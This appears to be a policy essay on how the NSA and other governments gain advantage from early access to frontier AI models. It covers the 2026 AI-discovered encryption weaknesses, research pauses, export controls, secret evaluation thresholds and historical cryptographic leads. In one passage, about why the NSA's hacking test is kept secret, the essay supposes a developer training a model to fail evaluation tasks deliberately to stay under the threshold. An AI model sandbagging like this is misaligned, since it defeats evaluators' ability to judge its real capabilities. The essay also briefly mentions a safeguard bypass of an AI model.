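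The concern about rules is stronger. The June directive immediately cancelled the Biden administration's safeguards for national security AI and allowed 90 days for a replacement, while telling agencies to provide frontier models "without delay". It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that adds little where the law already permits the surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the directive's language on civil liberties as lip service. Congress has not addressed AI in Section 702 surveillance, more than two years after the court first approved automated processing. This delay matters far more than 30 days of early access, and making agencies wait for a model's public release would do almost nothing to shorten it.

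Systems that agencies build early aren't always permanent. The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records ended after public criticism and action by Congress, but these came only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme.

### Whether better analysis protects the innocent

Defenders of AI analysis can reply that it would reduce wrongful targeting. A model that reads the whole conversation might avoid the mistakes of a tired analyst, who may confuse two people with the same name or misread a joke in a foreign language. The court also thought that automated processing could increase privacy, because people don't need to look at everything a machine has sorted.

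How much this helps depends on whom the agency screens. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If an agency runs it on 1,000 suspects, of whom 100 are dangerous, the model flags 90 of the dangerous people and nine harmless ones. It clears the other 891 harmless people, who might otherwise have faced an investigation. If the agency instead runs it on a million people, of whom 100 are dangerous, the model again flags 90 of the dangerous people, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, who make up more than 99% of everyone flagged.

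Human checks could remove many of these errors, but analysts may trust a confident answer too much. They may also fear blame for ignoring a warning more than for acting on a false one. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. An agency can test whether a model has matched the right phone to the right person. A prediction that someone will become violent is much harder to test, because if nothing happens, the model may have been wrong or something may have changed the person's mind.

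The reply is therefore strongest when an agency uses a model to recheck people it already suspects for good reason. Greater accuracy does not protect people whom officials target on purpose. If a government wants to harass the organisers of a lawful protest, a more accurate model will help it find more of them.

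## Knowing first: the encryption findings of 2026

Encryption keeps spy agencies from reading much of the traffic they collect. In December 2026 the public learned that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that the US government already knew. This gave the government an informational advantage, which is the benefit of knowing something important before other people do, or of deciding when they learn it. Early access can provide it in three ways:

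1. An agency can know what a model can do. If officials learn that a model is becoming good at breaking codes, they can move their own secrets to safer systems before the model has broken anything.
2. An agency can know what a model has found. Officials who know which code is weak, and why, can attack it or replace it.
3. An agency can control when others learn of a finding. Officials who can delay an announcement decide how long everyone else stays exposed and who hears early.

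In July 2026, researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes both attacks openly, since neither affected systems in use. From then on, anyone could know that frontier models were capable of original code-breaking research, but a government could still know more about what the unreleased models had found.

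### What a mathematical weakness is

Before two computers can exchange secret messages, they need to agree on a key without revealing it to anyone listening. Much of the internet does this with calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. RSA, one of the most common methods, relies on multiplying two enormous prime numbers. A computer can do this in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer repeats a step along a curve a secret number of times, and an attacker has to work out that number from the end point.

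People trust these problems to be hard because decades of attempts to find a shortcut have failed, but nobody has proved that they are. A mathematical weakness is such a shortcut, and its importance depends on how much work it saves. The best publicly known attack by an ordinary computer on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. The table shows how long that attack would take on an imaginary computer that performs a billion billion steps a second, and how long it would take with two invented shortcuts.

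| Steps needed | Time to find one key |
|---|---|
| 2^128 (no shortcut) | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About 14 days |

A cryptographer might call the curve "broken" in either of the last two cases, because the attack takes far less work than it should. Only the 2^80 attack would let anyone read messages, but the computer could find about 26 keys a year, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully. On a computer a thousand times slower, each key would take 38 years.

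A rich state could use a weakness of that size, but most criminals could not, and the real weaknesses may be of this kind. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, told journalists that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). That is more reassuring for people worried about their bank accounts than for people worried about what states might do.

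A mathematical weakness in an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, even those written without mistakes, so the remedy is to switch methods rather than patch individual programs. NIST, which sets US civilian encryption standards, has already approved post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Quantum computers could in theory solve the RSA and elliptic-curve problems quickly, but nobody has publicly shown one large enough. The new standards run on ordinary computers and rely on other problems, the best known of which involve lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A shortcut for one kind of problem usually doesn't help with another, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that the new standards do not share the weaknesses their models found.

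The new standards could still have weaknesses of their own. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography. The company said the research had no practical consequences for current systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Its publication two days before the government's warning caused a good deal of confusion. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) distinguishes this research from the secret findings and notes that the NSA has announced no plan to drop ML-KEM, one of the lattice methods affected. NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its standards.

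### From private talks to a public warning

The government and the leading AI companies kept the encryption findings private for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the companies began discussing them in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

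At some point officials also learned of particular weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say they found these separately and reported them to the government "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates.

The administration then asked the companies to pause such research. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all done so at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026, a copy of the Reuters story of 6 December). One of the two said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's came to a near standstill in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), The Information reported OpenAI's pause, the New York Times then reported the NSA's role, and Reuters was the first to report Google's pause.

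In a joint statement on 2 December, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA publicly warned that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster switch the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

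Britain's NCSC confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice research. Whitehouse said the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, but did not say when. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued their statement, confirming a Financial Times report from two days earlier that their models were behind the warning (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

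If the NSA asked Anthropic to pause because of what the company's models could do, it knew about that ability at least 32 to 62 days before the public warning, depending on when in October the pause began. Its lead in knowing the findings themselves had still not ended on 5 December, because the public did not yet know which methods were weak. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 would not have shortened that lead, since it covers access to models before release, not knowledge of findings made with them.

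### What remained secret

By then, the companies and governments had disclosed that there were weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption methods in use, and that switching methods would help. They had not named the methods, described the attacks or explained whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Outsiders could not tell whether the findings weakened some assumptions or broke a method completely.

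*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several experts' guesses about the secret. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. These views may be compatible, because a curve could be broken in the cryptographer's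 sense before anyone can read the messages it protects.

In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve for its own sensitive systems, including some widely used by websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA did not call these methods broken. But readers can use any advice on what to replace first to guess where a weakness might be. Saying less also has risks. A hospital that doesn't know which of its systems are most exposed may replace the wrong ones first, and Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down.

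Secret findings can also be worth money. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures to prove who may spend coins, and its price fell sharply after the warning. Anyone who knew the warning was coming could have profited by betting against Bitcoin, though no public evidence shows that anyone did.

### What the NSA has proposed

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has sent AI companies proposed rules for future work. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Soghoian writes that the NSA has already "shut down" the companies' research, but Reuters' sources described a request. The table separates what was already happening in early December from what was only proposed.

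| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Pause in AI code-breaking research | Under way at three companies at the NSA's request, according to Reuters' sources |
| Limits on customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption | Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening their own; the NSA is considering limits for commercial users generally |
| US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work | Proposal |
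| First look for the NSA at significant findings | Proposal |

A first look is a right to see a finding before anyone publishes it or shares it with others. The NSA has previously sought to review cryptography research, but AI companies may now produce far more of it. The effect of a first look would depend on when the company could publish. If the NSA had 14 days to comment and the company could then publish, the agency would gain a short lead. If the company had to wait for approval with no deadline, the NSA would also control when everyone else found out. The known outline of the proposal doesn't make clear which arrangement would apply.

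Clearances would let the government decide who may do the research. It often requires them for private staff on sensitive government work, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. AI companies employ experts from many countries, so they would have to seek exemptions or limit key research to American staff.

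Clearances could also make the NSA harder to criticise. A cryptographer needs access to the findings to check the agency's claims, and the government can withdraw the clearance of someone who talks. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know about the current findings have already sworn secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they speak out.

### Whether the NSA gained power

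The NSA's conduct so far largely fits its defensive mission. It warned the public sooner than the companies expected, and the switch it urged would stop the agency from using the weaknesses against anyone who completes the change. The companies also told CAISI, so the NSA was not the only government body that knew.

This would be stronger evidence of restraint if the NSA alone had known. Two companies had separately found weaknesses, so the agency had to expect that a foreign company or government might find them too. Even an agency that cared only about spying would then want its own country's networks to switch quickly.

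Until a system has switched to post-quantum encryption, someone who knows of a weakness in its current encryption may be able to read its traffic if they can intercept it and have enough computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

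Switching to new encryption does not protect messages that someone has already collected. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so they can read it later, and any agency with a large archive, including the NSA, could do the same. Someone who could forge digital signatures might also disguise spyware as a genuine software update, but only until devices stopped accepting the old signatures.

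No public evidence shows that the NSA or anyone else has used the weaknesses to read protected or stored traffic. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because decrypting a copy leaves no trace on the sender's or recipient's computer. Reading the traffic this way may also not be possible yet, since the companies thought that breaking encryption would take a great deal of computing power. The case strongly supports the premise that an agency learns of important capabilities early, but it shows only that a lasting advantage is plausible.

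Outside checks look weak. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process suits flaws in products, where the government can quietly tell the manufacturer. It is less suited to a weakness in an elliptic curve, which has no manufacturer, because telling everyone who uses the curve would amount to publishing the weakness. Outsiders also don't know whether the process's review board considered these findings.

Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them. The weaknesses had always existed, and the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but only people with access to classified information could say whether it was new to the NSA. If the NSA already knew, its advantage came from its own mathematicians, and AI reduced that advantage by letting two companies catch up.

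### "A monopoly over math"

US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. The fear is reasonable because AI companies are largely responsible for their own security, and a mathematical method may fit in a short document, which is much easier to steal than a model's weights. A pause reduces the amount of work that could be stolen. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this area. His view carries some weight because he was accepting limits on OpenAI's own research, though the company also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

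Critics reply that the research will continue elsewhere. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not. Anthropic and OpenAI cited a similar argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts also say the controls would harm national security.

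One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause could use up about two-thirds of the American lead in this kind of research. The actual setback is probably smaller, because Anthropic's models kept improving in other ways and the company can use the better models when it resumes the research.

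The critics are probably right that secrecy can't last. Two companies made their discoveries separately within months, which suggests that other companies with equally good models could do so too. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy for defence, but it doesn't remove the worry about what the NSA could do in the meantime. A few months of exclusive knowledge could be enough to protect the most important American systems, and also to read a great many of other people's messages.

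The pause may also delay research that defenders need. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world was just moving from RSA and elliptic curves to methods based on new mathematical problems (quoted in Willison, 2026). Public attempts to break the new methods would either increase confidence in them or expose flaws before everyone depended on them. If American companies stop looking and a serious flaw emerges after the switch, everyone will have to switch again. Officials seem to have this risk in mind, since they also want operators to build systems that can change methods quickly (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

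## Deciding who else gets access

A government can gain power from AI models without using them, by deciding which ones to restrict, for how long, and who receives them next. A company that gets a strong hacking model two weeks before its competitors can secure its products first, and a ministry that never gets the model has to defend itself with weaker tools.

This power can also lengthen an agency's head start, since an agency that already has a model stays ahead for as long as everyone else has to wait. The NSA therefore has a conflict of interest whenever it advises on a release. It might recommend a delay for good defensive reasons and still gain from it.

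### The classified threshold

The Federation of American Scientists points out that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the classified hacking threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The director has a reason to set the threshold low, because the NSA wants access to all the models and a lower threshold would bring more of them into the programme. Developers could still decline to hand over their models.

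Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argued that only the second step of the process is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*). A developer can't see the test or contest the result. Officials tell developers about assessments only "as appropriate", so a company might not know that its model has the label.

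The label has few direct consequences under the order, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become expected standards. A company that stays out may then face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. The firm also notes that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually gets one when federal agencies set standards.

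The main argument for keeping the test secret is that publishing it would help attackers and let developers cheat. Attackers could learn which skills and targets worry officials most. Suppose the test has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail ten of them on purpose, so that it scored 55 instead of 65 but was just as dangerous outside the test.

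This is a good reason to hide the tasks, but not everything else. Britain's AISI describes its tests and publishes results without revealing the solutions. US officials could do the same. They could also let a developer's security-cleared staff see a result and ask CAISI to repeat the test.

The argument is weaker still for the August framework, which isn't classified. The stated reasons for withholding it were national security and that the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). But agencies often publish draft rules they expect to change. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that more than 25 organisations from across the political spectrum asked the White House to publish the framework, partly because secrecy could entrench the large companies that had seen it.

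### When a request becomes a command

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called shortening the review period from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. But within four weeks, two White House offices had delayed a release by asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

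About 20 companies got the model at first. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI publicly objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

A request is voluntary if a company can refuse it and lose only the benefits on offer. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen what the government could do to Anthropic.

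| Date in 2026 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The department exempts an approved list from the Mythos 5 controls | About 100 companies and federal agencies may use Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | About 20 approved companies get it |
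| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Anthropic announces Fable 5's return for the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly | The public gets it |

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic with an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The restriction covered every foreign national, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

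After the partial reversal, the government still controlled who had access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic thus partly regained one of the products it had lost, after promising to cooperate on future releases.

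The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign user who sends a prompt receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A company sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls seven days later. A weak legal case may not restrain officials much, because an 18-day restriction can do serious commercial damage and end before a court rules on it.

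The government also has leverage as a large customer and through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law meant to make factories produce munitions. According to Platformer, the government threatened to use the act against Anthropic before the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

By late June, the request to OpenAI was therefore close to a command. No public evidence shows that officials threatened the company, and it may also have wanted defenders to have the model first. But it could hardly assume that it could refuse without consequences. A developer that refused such a request, released its model and suffered no retaliation would be better evidence that the system is voluntary.

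Supporters of the order, such as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), say its purpose is to give officials an "early look" that makes them more aware of security risks. Anthropic thinks a statute should let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would give officials more formal power than the order does, but it could also constrain them more by making them give reasons, meet deadlines and defend their decisions in court.

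### Reported rejections

In December, VandeHei reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowing them down. The administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", which VandeHei likened to a secret regulatory regime. Constantin (2026) repeated the account in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* but noted that The Next Web had not verified it.

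VandeHei did not name the models or their developers, or explain the grounds or legal authority for the decisions. Some of these cases may already be public. "Pulled back" could refer to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 might also count. If so, the report adds little to what people knew in July. If it refers to other models, the government has kept products from the public and only a small group knew.

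"Rejected" is also ambiguous, because the voluntary framework gives officials no power to reject a model. Officials may have advised against a release and the company agreed, or the company may have added safeguards and released the model later. Outsiders would find it hard to tell either case from an ordinary product delay. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that companies attending the August briefing were encouraged to share models as close to release as possible. This shortens the government's head start, but it also means that an objection would come when a delay is most disruptive.

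VandeHei called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking" and wrote that only the NSA had the skills and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that the NSA is not the only agency able to do this testing, though the NSA has far more people.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, President Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden role "almost certainly" influenced the choice, but offered no direct evidence.

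The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

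The task force's leaders warned AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. Companies therefore have to guess what would count as late and what the consequences would be. No public evidence shows that the task force itself approves or blocks models. It matters so far because the official who oversees the NSA now also leads the government's work on AI policy.

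### The NSA loses Mythos 5

The export controls on Anthropic also affected the NSA. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that some parts of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5. The NSA had been using the model to find software weaknesses, according to a New York Times report cited in *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, which Russia Herald reposted from the Russian state outlet RT.

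The Commerce Department had restricted access by foreigners, and the NSA employs US citizens, so the agency most likely lost access when Anthropic disabled the model for all customers to comply. It is unclear why only parts of the NSA were affected. Some offices may have had a copy on government computers. Others could have gone back to an older model, since Anthropic said its other models would remain available.

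The 26 June exemption covered government agencies as well as companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Public accounts don't establish whether it restored the NSA's access. If the NSA's loss of access followed the export controls, it lasted at most about 18 days.

The episode is evidence against the idea that the state is a single actor with secure control over AI. The NSA depended on a company's service, and another department's decision interrupted it. NSPM-11's rule against companies disabling such systems without federal approval would not have helped, because the shutdown followed a federal order. The NSA could probably have kept using the model if it had a copy of the weights on its own computers. The agency now has a stronger reason to ask for a copy, and having one would also make its work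 harder for Anthropic to see.

The episode is weaker evidence that power is dispersed. The Commerce Department and the NSA both answer to the president, who could settle a dispute between them without consulting Congress or a court.

### Allies and excluded states

Britain has the best-documented foreign access. AISI gave British intelligence agencies a way to access Mythos and tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. In April, OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, on its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Briefings like this describe what a model can do without letting officials use it.

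Anthropic's Project Glasswing extends access further, but its members are organisations. A bank that joins can search its own software, while the government of the country where it operates may have no access to Mythos. The number of members therefore doesn't show how many states can use the model for their own defence.

Even close allies could lose access suddenly. The June controls applied equally to British and Russian citizens. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the first approvals went to US organisations and covered their foreign employees. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but France's cyber agency could not unless it was on the approved list. When the Five Eyes warned in June that frontier AI could speed up cyberattacks, the controls still covered citizens of four of its five members.

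Exclusion does the most harm to systems that only the excluded country uses. Suppose a government runs 80 programs from global suppliers and 20 written in its own country, including its tax system. When American partners find flaws in the 80, the suppliers send patches to all their customers, so the excluded country loses little except early warning. Nobody abroad is likely to fix the other 20. The government's own staff must search them for flaws with weaker tools, while a foreign agency with the new model may be able to attack them.

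The United States has good reason to exclude hostile states, which could use the same model to attack American hospitals. That reason doesn't apply to friendly countries, though each extra recipient makes theft more likely. Excluded countries can wait for the public release or use open-weight models, which have tended to lag by two to six months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so excluding friendly countries could push them towards a rival of the United States. Ropes & Gray sees a similar risk for foreign developers, whose own governments may object if they submit models to an American spy agency.

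### Testing the claim of favouritism

Officials who select partners could use that power to reward friends. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. In the other, it holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

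Real evidence would be a case where officials treated two similar models or applicants differently for no good security reason. Internal messages mentioning loyalty, donations or revenge would be stronger evidence.

The closest thing to such a comparison is the treatment of Fable 5. Anthropic said that the bypass had exposed only minor, previously known flaws, and that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the government's existing hostility to Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials were acting on safety concerns or trying to crush a company they disliked.

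There are also innocent explanations. Officials may have feared that the same bypass would unlock Fable's more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic had an interest in playing down the risk. Two weeks later, the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Those limits lasted 13 days, compared with 18 for the controls on Anthropic, although withdrawing a product from existing customers is more disruptive than delaying a launch. The public evidence shows that the government treated the two companies differently, but it doesn't show that it did so for political reasons.

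There is stronger evidence that large companies have an advantage. The White House briefed them on the August framework but left out many smaller developers. It may have done so simply because the large companies make the models the framework covers, and Axios expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it. But a small company whose next model might cross the framework's threshold would have less time to prepare.

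To test for political favouritism, outsiders would need to know who was refused access as well as who received it. Suppose 40 similar organisations apply for 20 places, and half of them are donors to the president's party. If the places were assigned at random, donors would get 15 or more of them only about once in 500 times. A result like that would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove bias, because the donors might run more important infrastructure.

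## What the NSA's history with cryptography shows

The NSA had secret technical leads over the public long before it had AI models, and the best documented were in cryptography. Several are decades old, so historians can say roughly how long they lasted and what ended them, but it is too early to do so for any lead gained from the AI models of 2026.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked companies for an encryption method to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM offered one that grew out of its work on securing cash machines. The bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. According to the NSA's partly declassified history of the Cold War, the agency gave the leader of IBM's team a security clearance and worked with him. The method became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in July 1977.

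Staff at the NSA disagreed about whether to help. One side argued that securing American communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. Once the agency had decided to take part, staff debated how to limit the damage to its spying. A single influential standard might drive out competing methods, leaving the NSA with fewer to worry about.

DES scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In every round, parts of the message pass through eight substitution tables that replace one pattern of bits with another. Critics rightly thought the key was too short. They also suspected that the NSA had altered the tables to create a hidden way in, but the tables did not contain one.

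IBM's designers built the tables to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target's machine encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. Both messages are mixed with the same key bits, which cancel out when the two are compared, so the difference going into a table doesn't depend on the key. If a table usually turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will probably change from round to round and use that to work out the key. The designers made sure that no input difference would produce the same output difference more than a quarter of the time. A prediction that depends on ten tables would therefore hold less than once in a million tries.

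Coppersmith (1994), one of those designers, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team had known about this attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the attack and the reasons for the tables' design secret, because publishing them would have lost the United States an advantage in code-breaking. Biham and Shamir (1990) found the attack independently and, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used it to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. An improved attack on all 16 rounds still needed the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. Coppersmith had an interest in defending the design, but the attackers' own figures support his account.

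The secret lead lasted about 16 years, and IBM kept quiet for even longer. Biham and Shamir say in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith told them about the earlier discovery only shortly before their book went to the publisher.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. It also found that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the tables but had not tampered with the design. A less redacted copy of the NSA's history adds that the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that 56 was a compromise. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so guessing a 56-bit key takes 256 times as much work as guessing a 48-bit one, and guessing a 64-bit key takes 256 times as much again.

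At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought that for $10 million to $12 million someone could build a machine to try every key in six months to ten years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. The public record doesn't show when the NSA could first do the same.

With the agency's help, DES therefore resisted clever attackers with little money, but eventually not those who could afford a powerful enough machine. That suited the NSA, which had to both protect American communications and intercept foreign ones. The agency probably believed the standard was good enough for American business, since it recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds.

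### GCHQ and public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people exchanging secret messages had to share a key beforehand. Armed forces had to distribute huge quantities of keys, and James Ellis, who worked at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wondered whether they could avoid doing so. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls finding a wartime Bell Telephone report about an odd way to protect phone calls. The person receiving the call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, which an eavesdropper could not do. This required no shared secret because the receiver took part in the scrambling.

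Ellis proved in January 1970 that encryption could work in the same way but did not have a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes only their product, N. To send a message M, the sender raises it to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Recovering M requires knowing P and Q.

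For example, if P is 5 and Q is 7, then N is 35. To send the number 2, the sender computes 2^35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient raises 18 to the fifth power and divides by 7, which leaves a remainder of 2, then raises 18 to the third power and divides by 5, which also leaves 2. The exponents 5 and 3 come from P and Q, and the two remainders together identify the message. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, but a real N would be hundreds of digits long.

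Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key encryption in 1976. In April 1977 three researchers at MIT described the RSA method, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ was about six years ahead on the idea and three years and four months ahead on a working method. It did not acknowledge its discovery until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

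GCHQ seems to have gained little power from its lead. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British did not see their discovery as a solution to the problem of distributing keys and never thought of digital signatures, which now protect software updates and payments. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Ellis, who says the story began with the burden of distributing keys. But Ellis doesn't mention signatures, and academics developed most of the uses that made the idea valuable. Ellis also deliberately left out specific applications, so GCHQ may have used the idea more than outsiders know.

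### Reviewing papers before publication

The NSA "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public", according to its own history. One idea was to treat academic papers as weapons exports. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who had been promoting this idea there, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) from his home address, warning that a coming conference might break arms-export law. The IEEE held the conference anyway, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would protect the presenters. The government took no action.

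The Senate committee concluded in 1978 that Meyer had acted alone and that the NSA had not harassed researchers. The NSA's history also says he acted alone, but it adds that his proposal was among several the agency was considering, which makes his letter look less like one employee's eccentricity. The committee's inquiry used more than 200 pages of documents, but its short public summary did not mention that the agency was considering such proposals.

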